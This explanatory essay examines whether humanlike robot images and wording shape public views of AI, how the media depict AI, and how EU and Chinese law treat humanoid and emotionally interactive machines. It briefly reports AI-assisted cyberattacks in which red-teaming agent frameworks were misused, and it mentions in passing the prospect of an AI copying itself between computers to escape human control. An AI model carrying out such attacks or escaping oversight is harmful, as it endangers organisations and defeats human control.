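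The researchers then told other groups how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. The published odds ratios imply that about 13% of participants chose the autonomous drone when the two were equally accurate, and about 60% when it was modestly more accurate. Telling people that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In a separate survey, 300 people who received no accuracy figures guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets 55% of the time and the piloted one 37%.

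None of these researchers varied what the weapon looked like. Carpenter varied its name, Young and Carpenter varied its name and whether people had just been thinking about films, Horowitz varied its usefulness, and Rosendorf and colleagues varied its accuracy and the accountability of the officers. The phrase "killer robots" had no effect, which is slight evidence that a humanlike image wouldn't matter much either, if the phrase brings one to mind. But people may picture a Terminator whichever name they read. Researchers could test the effect of appearance directly by showing some participants a photograph of a missile-like drone and others one of an armed humanoid, and stating the same accuracy for both.

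### From feeling threatened to wanting a ban

A humanlike body might increase support for regulation indirectly, by making a machine seem more threatening or more like something with a mind. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between those perceptions and support for regulation in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. All participants read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant, with no mention of a body. In one version, Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and once stopped its calculations to read about the wind. In another, it could feel, and enjoyed a cool breeze.

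Participants then rated how harmful AI might be and how strongly they supported global bans on advanced AI developments, such as sentient AI and AI-enhanced humans. Describing Corion as autonomous made AI in general seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested this, but did not change support for bans in any of them (*p* = .34, .40 and .94). Describing Corion as sentient increased support for bans in one experiment (*d* = 0.30), reduced it in the next and made no difference in the last and largest.

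People who thought AI was more harmful supported bans more, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.58. Even so, the descriptions may have changed perceived harm too little to produce a detectable change in support. In the first experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations, and harm correlated with support for bans at 0.51. If the whole correlation were causal, support would rise by only about 0.14 standard deviations (0.28 × 0.51). The observed rise was 0.12, which an experiment with 254 people can't distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, with 1,451 people, the same calculation gives an expected rise of about 0.06, but the researchers found none.

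A humanlike body would have to affect support for regulation through the same steps, and each one weakens the effect. The sentient Corion seemed to have more of a mind than the insentient one, by more than two standard deviations in the second experiment. That difference is much larger than any picture of a robot is likely to produce, and it still didn't reliably change support for bans.

There are two reasons for caution. The bans concerned AI in general, not Corion, and someone might want to ban only one unsettling android. The results also differ from those of Złotowski and colleagues, who found that describing robots as disobedient increased opposition to robotics research, perhaps because disobedience may worry people more than an assistant taking up reading.

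### How much regulation people already want

Most people want AI regulated before they see any picture. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. On average, respondents in every country clearly agreed that AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest in India and South Africa.

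Participants also chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. They picked proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Their preferences for government over company control, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter as strong. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, had a stronger preference for safety, while political ideology made no difference. If a humanlike robot makes AI seem riskier, it should also strengthen the preference for safety, but the proposals concerned AI at work, in policing and in war, and none specified a machine's shape.

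Specific rules are popular too. Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It* reports that more than 70% of Americans want the right to deal with a human instead of an AI in medical, legal, educational and government settings. Support crossed party lines and included regular AI users. The survey sampled 2,122 adults, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support* (2026). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans and parole.

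Someone may favour strict rules for humanoid robots but distrust the government to write them, and so tell a pollster that the government should stay out of it. In February 2026, 67% of the Americans surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. In both surveys, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

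Question wording can also raise apparent support. In a 2023 survey, the Sentience Institute found that 71% of Americans supported government regulation that slows AI development. When it instead asked whether people opposed such regulation, 37% said they did. The two figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of people seem to have agreed with whichever statement they read. In the same survey, 72% supported a global ban on "robot-human hybrids", but the researchers didn't define the term, and people may have been thinking of cyborgs rather than androids.

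### How much a picture could add

When most people already support a rule, a picture of a humanoid has less room to increase support. Suppose the picture makes everyone more favourable to the rule by 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the smallest average effect Bingaman's experiment would usually have detected. Assuming opinions follow a bell curve, the table shows how many more people would say yes and how many participants each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

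| Support without the picture | Support with the picture | Rise (percentage points) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 8 | 620 |
| 73% | 79% | 6 | 740 |
| 90% | 93% | 3 | 1,280 |

Support in the Johns Hopkins survey was high enough to limit how much further it could rise, noticeably but not severely. The limit becomes severe when nearly everyone already agrees, as they do that AI shouldn't make parole decisions unsupervised. A yes-or-no question also misses people who already support a rule and come to support it more strongly. For rules that nearly everyone supports, researchers would do better to ask how important the rule is, or what people would give up to have it.

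With support at 73%, a picture has more room to lower it than to raise it. A decrease of 0.2 standard deviations would bring it down to 66%. Schneider and colleagues did not ask whether people wanted more or less regulation, but people found Dax warmer and more competent than Starship, so a company might hope that a friendly face would weaken demands for rules.

The pictures of the Terminator and the humanoids did not change opinion in 2020, even though the average score was about 2.5 out of 4 and could have moved a long way in either direction. A likely explanation is that people's reasons for wanting rules have little to do with a machine's shape. For example, someone refused benefits by a program may want to appeal to a person who can change the decision. The program usually has no body, and giving it a face wouldn't solve the problem.

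A robot's appearance may affect which rules people want more than whether they want rules at all. A city council might hear more demands to delete footage if residents have met a robot like Dax, and more demands for an explanation if they have met one like Starship. Both demands are reasonable for either robot, since each can record people who never agreed to it.

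## Which images should be used to explain AI risk?

The choice of picture for an article about AI may matter even if a picture of a humanoid robot hardly changes how much regulation people want, because readers may also use pictures to work out what AI is. *Generative AI models generate AI hype* cites a British survey in which most people couldn't give a plausible definition of AI and 25% defined it as robots. The paper attributes this partly to media images, though a survey can't show where people got the idea.

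### What newspapers print

People appeared far more often than robots in pictures of AI in leading German newspapers and magazines, although critics often complain that humanoid robots dominate such pictures. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, examined 818 images from 589 articles with AI in the headline or subtitle, published in 2019 or in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People made up 44% of the objects that coders listed in the 2019 images and 45% in the later ones, and were usually someone the article was about, such as a scientist or a manager. Robots fell from 16% to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%.

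These figures are not shares of images, because one image can contain several objects. In 2019, the coders found about 35 robots in 150 images, so at most nearly one image in four showed a robot. In the later year, they found 67 robots in 668 images, or at most about one in ten. But the number of images more than quadrupled, so readers of these papers came across about twice as many robots. The robots also became more uniform. The researchers classed 97% of them as "humanoid cyborgs", up from 80% in 2019, though that label covers both plain humanoids and androids.

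Only 8% of the later articles on generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, had a robot picture. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues conclude that robot pictures mostly accompany suitable topics, such as reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a program for successful actions. This conclusion is generous, because reinforcement learning also trains programs that have no body. In 2019, robot pictures also accompanied articles on medical AI, though only two of those articles were about robots in the operating room.

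Other counts have produced different results. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, used software to sort news images into groups. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues' summary, robots were the most common type and became more common from 2015 to 2019. In a 2019 conference paper, Kong found people in 72% of the New York Times's AI images and 85% of China Daily's, but when those images showed an AI application, it was typically a humanoid robot.

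None of these counts covers stock photo libraries, the critics' main target. Maggie Mustaklem, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, says in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* that the libraries offer journalists little besides robots, blue brains and screens of code. Unlike a newspaper with its own photographers, a small website on a deadline probably can't photograph the scientist instead, so the German figures may understate how many robots readers see elsewhere.

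### The race and gender of the figures

In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) argue that most portrayals of AI are white in colour, ethnicity or both. They draw their examples from humanoid robots, chatbots, stock images, and film and television. In their search engine results for AI, every image that wasn't abstract either had Caucasian features or was literally white. One explanation they consider is that the people who make the machines and the pictures are mostly White.

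An opinion piece in Quillette (2021) objects that most robots have plastic surfaces and that white is the natural colour of plastic. This may explain why real robots are white, but an illustrator can choose any colour, and plastic doesn't explain why robots have Caucasian faces. Neither side tested whether a robot's colour changes what readers think of AI or who they imagine working on it.

The evidence on gender concerns the people in the pictures more than the machines. An analysis of 28,199 AI-related images from news media, social media and other online sources found that most faces were male and that the images often showed women as disempowered or in stereotyped roles. In the German newspapers, men made up 50% of the people pictured in 2019 and 62% in the later year. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues consider this lead too small to call male dominance.

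### The case against humanoid pictures

Dihal and Duarte (2023) make the most developed argument against humanlike images in *Better Images of AI*, a guide for people who choose or make pictures of AI. They argue that a humanlike figure suggests a machine acting of its own will, which hides the people who built it and are accountable for it. It also leads readers to confuse AI with robotics and to expect humanlike intelligence. Readers may then fear imaginary machines and overlook harms from existing ones. They write that even when the subject is weapons, a picture of an android with a gun misleads people about what autonomous weapons look like.

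The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 illustrate the problem. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out the steps of an attack. Developers made these tools for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to find weaknesses. The attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

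The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale. The agency's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is a guide to protecting an organisation from such attacks. Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), similarly predicts that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want but will probably help them work faster and on a larger scale.

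A picture of a hooded humanoid typing at a keyboard would misrepresent this news, because people decided to launch the attacks and no robot took part. It would also make the threat look new and strange, so the manager of a small firm might conclude that ordinary precautions are useless. The NCSC instead said that organisations neglecting basic security now have less room for error.

Some critics of robot pictures overcorrect by describing AI as a tool without agency. *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, for example, argues that such pictures obscure this. The description fits pattern-finding software better than it fits software that carries out an attack step by step. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes attackers as increasingly delegating to machines. Readers need to know which steps the software takes by itself and which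 a person takes, and no photograph can show that.

Dihal and Duarte also object that humanoid pictures sow "misplaced fears" of AI overthrowing or replacing humans. Whether those fears are misplaced is disputed, but the advice on pictures is the same either way. Someone who believes that an AI system could one day escape human control has just as much reason to avoid humanoid pictures, because a program doesn't need a body to copy itself between computers.

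### The case for humanoid pictures

When an article is about a humanoid robot, a picture of one is accurate. Researchers discussing AI pictures for AIhub (2022) noted that robotics is easier to illustrate than the rest of AI, because you can show a robot doing something. The news story about the child kicked by a robot at a martial arts show needed a picture of that robot. A picture of a wheeled robot would have hidden the risk of a fall.

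This exception matters more than it did when Dihal and Duarte wrote their guide, because manufacturers now ship tens of thousands of humanoids a year. The guide's claim that even robots running on AI tend not to look human was a fair description in early 2023.

Humanoid pictures may also hold readers' attention. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite research showing that images attract more attention than text and are easier to remember. That finding applies to images in general, and doesn't show that a humanoid holds attention better than a photograph of a hospital whose computers have stopped working. The same research also gives critics a reason to worry, because readers often follow a picture when it conflicts with the text beside it. A memorable picture of the wrong thing could therefore do more harm than a dull one.

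Defenders can also point out that the measured effects are small. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, pictures of real humanoids and film villains had no reliable effect of their own on Americans' support for AI, which suggests that replacing them with better pictures wouldn't change support much either. But the experiment didn't test understanding, and a picture could leave a reader's support unchanged while leading them to think that a chatbot is a kind of robot.

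### Does humanlike wording change opinions?

Writers can also make AI seem human without a picture by saying that a program "thinks" or "decides". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such wording on Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. The analysis covered the 815 who passed a reading test.

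Most of the packets were about either large language models (the programs behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which choose what to show people on services such as Netflix). The researchers edited each packet into a humanlike and a plain version with the same content. For example, a statement that nobody fully understood language models referred to how they "think and make the decisions they do" in the humanlike version and to "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain version.

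The 13 measures covered who was responsible for harms involving AI, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it would replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than another. Unlike a *p*-value, a Bayes factor can provide evidence of no effect.

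When the two technologies were combined, the evidence on 12 of the 13 measures favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The evidence was inconclusive on the other measure, which asked whether AI will match human teachers. About 360 people read each version, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations in how far opinions moved, so any immediate effect is probably small. The results for each technology alone are less certain, with five measures inconclusive for language models and three for recommendation systems.

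A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, with a Bayes factor above 147,000. They also became less confident in safety testing (37). The evidence suggested little or no change in how much responsibility they assigned to users and developers, and was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

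This group's answers show that a single reading session can change opinions, but they are weaker evidence than the comparison between the two wordings. Hou and colleagues compared the group's answers before and after reading, without a similar group that read nothing. The questions about safety testing were also different the second time, which could account for some of that change, but the question about society was the same both times.

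Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style. They also note that reading such language for years might affect people differently from reading it for half an hour. Their participants had presumably already read and heard many times that chatbots "think", so the plain version may have come too late to make a difference.

### Calling a chatbot warm or precise

A German study seems at first to contradict this. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed either the benefits of AI or its risks, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither.

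The researchers report that machine-like wording increased trust, but judging by the published estimates, the effect depended on the rest of the article. In the article about risks, calling the chatbot precise raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, and calling it empathetic raised it by 0.28. In the article about benefits, precise wording made no difference, and empathetic wording lowered trust by 0.12 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Machine-like wording seems to have reassured readers when the article had given them a reason to worry.

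Silva Luna and colleagues also used a different kind of wording from Hou. Calling a chatbot precise and objective is a claim about how well it works, while changing "think" to "mechanisms" leaves an article's claims mostly the same. So the two studies are compatible if readers respond mainly to what a text claims.

In a second experiment, 868 Germans chatted with either Kai, a program with a picture of a person and a warm style, or InfoBot, which had a picture of a computer chip and a terse style. Trust did not differ reliably between the two (*p* = .19), although people felt more of a personal connection with Kai, by about half a point. Because the picture, name and style changed together, we can't tell what effect the picture had alone.

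Across these experiments, an article's claims about AI changed opinion more reliably than humanlike wording or a humanlike picture did. This comparison is rough because the studies asked different questions in different countries. Nobody has varied all three in the same article.

### What the guidance is based on

The Better Images of AI project has run a free library of alternative pictures since December 2021. Dihal and Duarte based its guide on roundtables and workshops with more than 100 people from technology, the media, education, research, policy and the arts. They advise against anthropomorphism, white robots, science fiction references, glowing brains and several other clichés. They recommend four principles:

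- honesty, which means showing what the technology can do and nothing more
- humanity, which means showing people working with AI instead of AI as a person
- necessity, which means picturing AI only when the story is about AI
- specificity, which means showing the particular technology or its effects

Others have adopted this advice. Wageningen University & Research's *How to depict artificial intelligence?* recommends the guide to the university's staff and warns that clichéd images can make AI seem magical or beyond human control. Mustaklem advises journalists to first identify what kind of AI an article is about, and suggests that its author, who usually knows the system best, help choose the picture.

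The advice is hard to follow. Mustaklem found that none of the project's pictures suited the work of a healthcare client. Image generators don't solve the problem, because they learned from the same clichés. When the Reuters Institute's interviewer asked ChatGPT for a picture of recent developments in AI, it produced one of a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens.

The guidance rests on expert opinion, and apparently no published study has tested whether the alternative pictures help readers understand AI better. An abstract collage might be just as confusing as a robot. In a simple test, researchers could give people the same article about the autumn cyberattacks with a humanoid hacker, a picture from the alternative library, a photograph of a person at a computer, or no picture, and then ask who launched the attacks, whether a robot was involved and what an organisation should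 do to protect itself. If half the readers of one version answered a question correctly, detecting a rise to 60% with another picture would take about 390 people per version.

### Choosing a picture now

Until someone runs that test, communicators have to rely on a mixture of evidence and reasoning. The table separates the two.

| Advice | Tested on readers? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Show the system at issue | No | Reasoning by Dihal and Duarte and by Mustaklem |
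| Don't use a humanoid to illustrate AI without a body | Only for opinions, with no reliable average effect | Reasoning that it misleads readers about what AI is |
| Avoid words such as "thinks" | Yes, with little or no immediate effect | Hou and colleagues |
| Name the people responsible | Not with pictures | Reasoning, plus experiments in which people blamed developers and managers when a story mentioned them |
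| State ability and limits in words | Partly | Claims about danger, ability or obedience changed opinions in several experiments, but nobody tested whether readers understood AI better |

For the cyberattacks, a photograph of staff at an affected organisation would be honest, and a simple diagram could show a person instructing the attack software, which then searches for an old security gap. The caption should state that people launched the attacks and identify the steps the software carried out alone. These choices are based on reasoning about accuracy. The experiments suggest only that readers are more likely to respond to what the caption states than to its tone.

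For an accident involving a two-legged delivery robot, the editor should show that robot, preferably beside a person for scale. The caption can add the robot's weight, whether it was moving by itself or under remote control, and which company was operating it. If the photograph shows a friendly face with two large eyes, the caption can also point out where the cameras are.

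## Should the law treat humanlike machines differently?

Lawmakers can regulate machines with form-neutral or form-based rules. A form-neutral rule, such as a speed limit for every robot on the pavement, applies to what a machine does, whatever it looks like. A form-based rule, such as a requirement that every android wear a badge, applies because the machine resembles a person. Some rules fall in between because they apply to humanlike behaviour, such as conversation, whatever the machine looks like.

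### The android fallacy

The best-known argument for applying the same rules to robots whatever they look like comes from *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* (2016), by law professor Neil Richards and roboticist William Smart. They argue that lawyers understand new technology through metaphors, and that a bad metaphor for robots could have disastrous consequences. They most want lawyers to reject the idea that robots are "just like people" and that a humanoid robot differs meaningfully from other robots, which they call the android fallacy. A judge would commit it by reasoning that a delivery robot with a head and legs chose to take a corner too fast, while a box on wheels running the same program merely malfunctioned. Roboticists encourage the mistake when they call cameras "eyes" or describe a robot as "scared" of an obstacle.

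Richards and Smart also wrote that robots are tools and will remain so for many years. That claim holds up less well now that AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their argument about looks doesn't depend on it, because if a program's ability to plan ever matters in court, it should matter just as much when the program has no body.

Form-based rules also need a dividing line, and human-likeness is a poor basis for one. Suppose a legislature set special safety rules for any robot scoring above 50 on the ABOT scale of human-likeness. BINA48, which scores 73, would have to follow them, although it has almost no body and could hardly knock anyone over. Thor has nearly all the limbs of a person but scores 42, so it would be exempt. A manufacturer whose robot scored just above 50 could avoid the rules with a cosmetic change, such as removing its eyebrows.

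### When looks cause the harm

A robot's human shape still affects how people respond to it. Calo, a law professor, argues that robots feel more like social actors than any earlier technology did, and that soldiers have sometimes risked their safety to save military robots. Under the doctrine of transferred intent, courts treat someone who swings at one person and hits another as having meant to hit the second. They normally would not do so if the person had been vandalising a wall and hit a bystander by accident, but Calo suggests, for example, that they arguably should if the target was an anthropomorphic robot.

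The best argument for rules based on a machine's appearance is that looking human can cause harm by itself. If a passer-by mistakes an android for a security guard and follows its directions into a closed street, its speed and weight have nothing to do with the mistake. Lawmakers already regulate appearance for this reason. American law generally requires toy guns to have an orange tip because a police officer might mistake one for a real gun.

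The toy-gun argument supports rules for androids but not for plain humanoids. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather (2025), a standards specialist, argues more broadly that humanoids need new standards because existing robot standards overlook balance, emotional influence and contact with untrained users. These are real gaps, but none of these problems depends on a human shape. A two-wheeled robot can lose its balance, a chatbot can influence someone's emotions, and untrained people meet robot vacuum cleaners every day. Lawmakers can regulate each problem directly, whether or not the machine is humanoid.

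### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. A legal person doesn't have to be human; a company is one, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued. The proposal also called for a definition of "smart autonomous robots", a European agency for robotics and AI, and a reporting system for companies that use such robots, according to Cofone (2018). Cofone objected that the consequences were unclear and that the Parliament had not properly identified which machines it meant.

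Oxford Law Blogs' *Robots' Legal Personality* (2017) gives the main argument in favour. Because of machine learning, manufacturers often can't foresee what a smart robot will do, so it may be hard to find them at fault. In the post's example, a self-driving car causes an accident. If the car were liable in place of its owner or driver, it might also need the power to own property and make contracts.

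A car doesn't look like a person, so this argument doesn't rest on the android fallacy. *I, Robot?*, a 2024 legal chapter (unrelated to the Dutch photograph experiments of the same name), argues that fiction has distorted much of the debate by leading people to imagine true AI as a human-level mind in a humanoid body. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the point about foresight.

A more serious objection to making robots legal persons is that they might be unable to pay compensation. A robot owns only what somebody gives it, so a delivery company could give each robot €1,000 and leave an injured pedestrian unable to recover more than that. Compulsory insurance, which the European Parliament also suggested in 2017, would compensate the pedestrian without making the robot a legal person. In October 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

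### Who pays for a defective robot

The EU has dealt with much of the foresight problem by not requiring proof of fault. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were careful, and it covers AI and other software as well as psychological harm, according to Inside Privacy (2026). If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim must still be able to claim from a business inside it, as EUbusiness explains.

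These rules apply whatever the product's shape, but its appearance could affect whether a court finds it defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts consider its presentation and design. A robot with large eyes might lead people to expect that it will notice a child in its path. The same weak sensors could therefore count as a defect in a humanoid robot but not in a box-shaped one. No court has yet decided such a case under the new directive.

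The directive also leaves part of the foresight problem unsolved. Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Countries may depart from this defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it. A person harmed by a learning robot's unforeseeable failure could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

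EU member states must bring their laws into line with the directive by 9 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 moved the cut-off for products a day earlier, so the directive covers those placed on the market after 8 December. Humanoids placed on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules. By mid-August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their laws, according to Reed Smith. Victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law for longer.

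### Safety rules for machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before selling a machine. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, and replaces a 2006 directive. It defines machinery mainly as a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system and a specific application. The definitions don't mention human shape, and they cover both a humanoid robot and a box on wheels.

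Some of the requirements are nevertheless much harder for a two-legged robot to meet. Machines must be stable enough not to fall over. If their shape doesn't make them stable, the manufacturer must provide a way to anchor them, but anchoring is little use for a robot that walks. A power failure must not create a hazard. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to its motors, though if the work requires the power to stay on, the manufacturer may use a monitored stop instead. A standing humanoid would have to kneel before its power was cut, or stay powered. When current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

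Other provisions require a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions, and to communicate its plans to operators. A robot without a face can comply by speaking. Manufacturers must also take account of psychological stress from interacting with a machine, which could include the unease people feel near an android.

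The rule on foreseeable misuse could matter more. It requires manufacturers to design for any misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". If people predictably stand too close to robots with friendly faces, a manufacturer that adds such a face will have to allow for that. A rule that applies whatever a machine looks like can therefore cover reactions to its appearance without defining "humanlike".

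The regulation's exceptions depend on use. It exempts specific equipment for fairgrounds and amusement parks, which could lead to disputes over humanoids in theme parks. Exhibitors may also show noncompliant machines at trade fairs if they post a sign disclosing this, but they must protect people during demonstrations. At a European trade fair, that duty would apply to an exhibitor demonstrating a robot like the one that kicked a child at a martial arts show in China.

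### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing human-likeness. It requires companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know when they are interacting with one, unless it is obvious. The rule has been in force since 2 August 2026 for systems of every risk class, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Amendments in July delayed other parts of the Act but not this one, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

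Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is already obvious. Appearance matters only because it can affect whether this is obvious. A talking robot with a metal head probably needs no notice, while a convincing android might. The duty covers only AI, so Article 50 apparently doesn't require anyone to disclose that a hidden person is speaking through an android, as happens with the remotely operated Geminoid robots.

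It is less clear whether the duty covers every talking robot. In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery to a list of products that mostly follow their own safety laws. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in those products. High-risk AI here means roughly AI that performs a safety function in a machine that an outside body must check. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists the articles that still apply as Article 6(1), the new Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112, which leaves out Article 50.

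Read literally, this frees a robot from the disclosure duty if a single high-risk AI system both keeps it from hitting people and handles its conversations. A separate chat program on the same robot would still have to comply. Legislators probably didn't mean to give a talking robot a lighter duty than a chatbot, because their stated aim was to remove overlapping rules for machinery. The Commission must add safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, but the list of requirements these must reflect doesn't include the disclosure duty in Article 50 either.

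China regulates humanlike behaviour more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered AI products or services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and interact with people emotionally. Five government departments issued the final measures on 10 April 2026. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the final measures cover services that provide *continuing* emotional interaction. That wording excludes a customer service program that answers a question and then ends the exchange.

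China's rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services, which took effect on 15 July, require companies to assess safety before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules apply whether or not a service has a physical body, although Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) is illustrated with a child playing Go against a robot. A companion robot that keeps up an emotional relationship with its owner should be covered because of what its software does, but a silent humanoid in a factory should not.

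China is addressing AI with a physical body separately from other humanlike AI. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a guide by Chinese lawyers, describes three layers of regulation: the measures on emotional interaction, draft rules on digital humans that appear on screens, and a 2026 system of standards for humanoid robots and other AI with a body. The standards single out humanoids and address their physical safety.

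### Standards for robots that balance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance and could topple without power. The draft covers robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms. It would cover a two-wheeled box that balances itself but not a humanoid torso on a stable wheeled base. In its original proposal, ISO explained that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines and that the standards for industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving around.

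Like the Machinery Regulation, the draft classifies machines by a physical property, not by their resemblance to humans. But it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls. A humanoid delivering parcels on a pavement would therefore fall outside it. ISO 13482, the service robot standard that ISO is revising, is closer to this case and covers physical contact between robots and people.

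One proposed standard, ISO 26264-1, applies specifically to humanoid robots, whether they walk or roll. It would set quality, security and privacy requirements for the data developers use to train them (ISO, 2026). ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

| Rule | What triggers it | Does it reach bodies or conversation? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm from a defective product | Both, in any shape | National laws due by 9 December 2026 |
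| EU Machinery Regulation | A powered machine with moving parts | Bodies, in any shape | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI that interacts directly with people | Mainly conversation, with doubts about some robots | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| China's measures on humanlike interaction | Continuing emotional interaction that imitates a person | Conversation, including through a robot | In force since 15 July 2026 |
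| ISO 25785-1 | Active balance in an industrial workplace | Bodies | Committee draft |
| ISO 26264-1 | Data for humanoid robots | Neither directly | Working draft |

### One injury, two robots

Suppose the two delivery robots from the beginning, the wheeled box and the humanoid, operate in an EU country that has adopted the new liability rules. Both were sold after the cut-off. Their shared navigation program takes corners too fast. Each robot knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist and loses €20,000 in medical costs and wages.

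If the cornering speed is a defect, the manufacturer owes the pedestrian €20,000 whether or not the robot looks human, and the robot itself owes nothing. If another firm wrote the program, it may be liable too, in which case the pedestrian can collect the whole sum from either firm. Whether the delivery company also has to pay depends on national law, and usually on whether it was careless, for example by ignoring earlier reports of near misses.

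The public would probably see the two accidents almost the same way. The earlier experiments suggest slightly more blame for the humanoid itself and little change in blame for the people behind it. The survey by Schneider and colleagues also found no reliable difference in liability for such a collision, but participants had to pick a single party, so they could not blame both the robot and its owner.

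Suppose people would put 10% of the blame, worth €2,000, on the humanoid. That is about the most that Joo's participants gave an AI on average. Under the directive, the pedestrian doesn't lose this money, because the manufacturer owes the full amount and can seek contributions from other firms afterwards. In a system where jurors divide the fault among the parties, some of that 10% could shift to the pedestrian and reduce the compensation. Some of the blame shifted to the victims in this way in the mock-jury study by Nguyen and colleagues.

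The robot's form could still affect the outcome in court. If the humanoid fell on the pedestrian instead of running into them, the pedestrian could argue that it broke the stability requirement, which would help to prove a defect. A court can also reduce compensation if the victim was careless. Someone who stepped in front of the humanoid because its head had turned towards them has a better excuse than someone who stepped in front of the box. Schneider and colleagues found signs of this kind of confidence in a robot's safety. People who had seen Dax, the delivery robot with a head, were more likely than those who had seen Starship to agree that the robot couldn't harm anyone unless someone programmed it to (*p* = .024).

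The pedestrian may find it harder to get evidence than compensation. The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machines to be able to record the decisions of their safety software, but manufacturers have to keep those records for only one year, and only so that national authorities can check compliance. The pedestrian normally has three years to sue. A court can order a company to disclose evidence only if the company still has it.

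### What lawmakers can do

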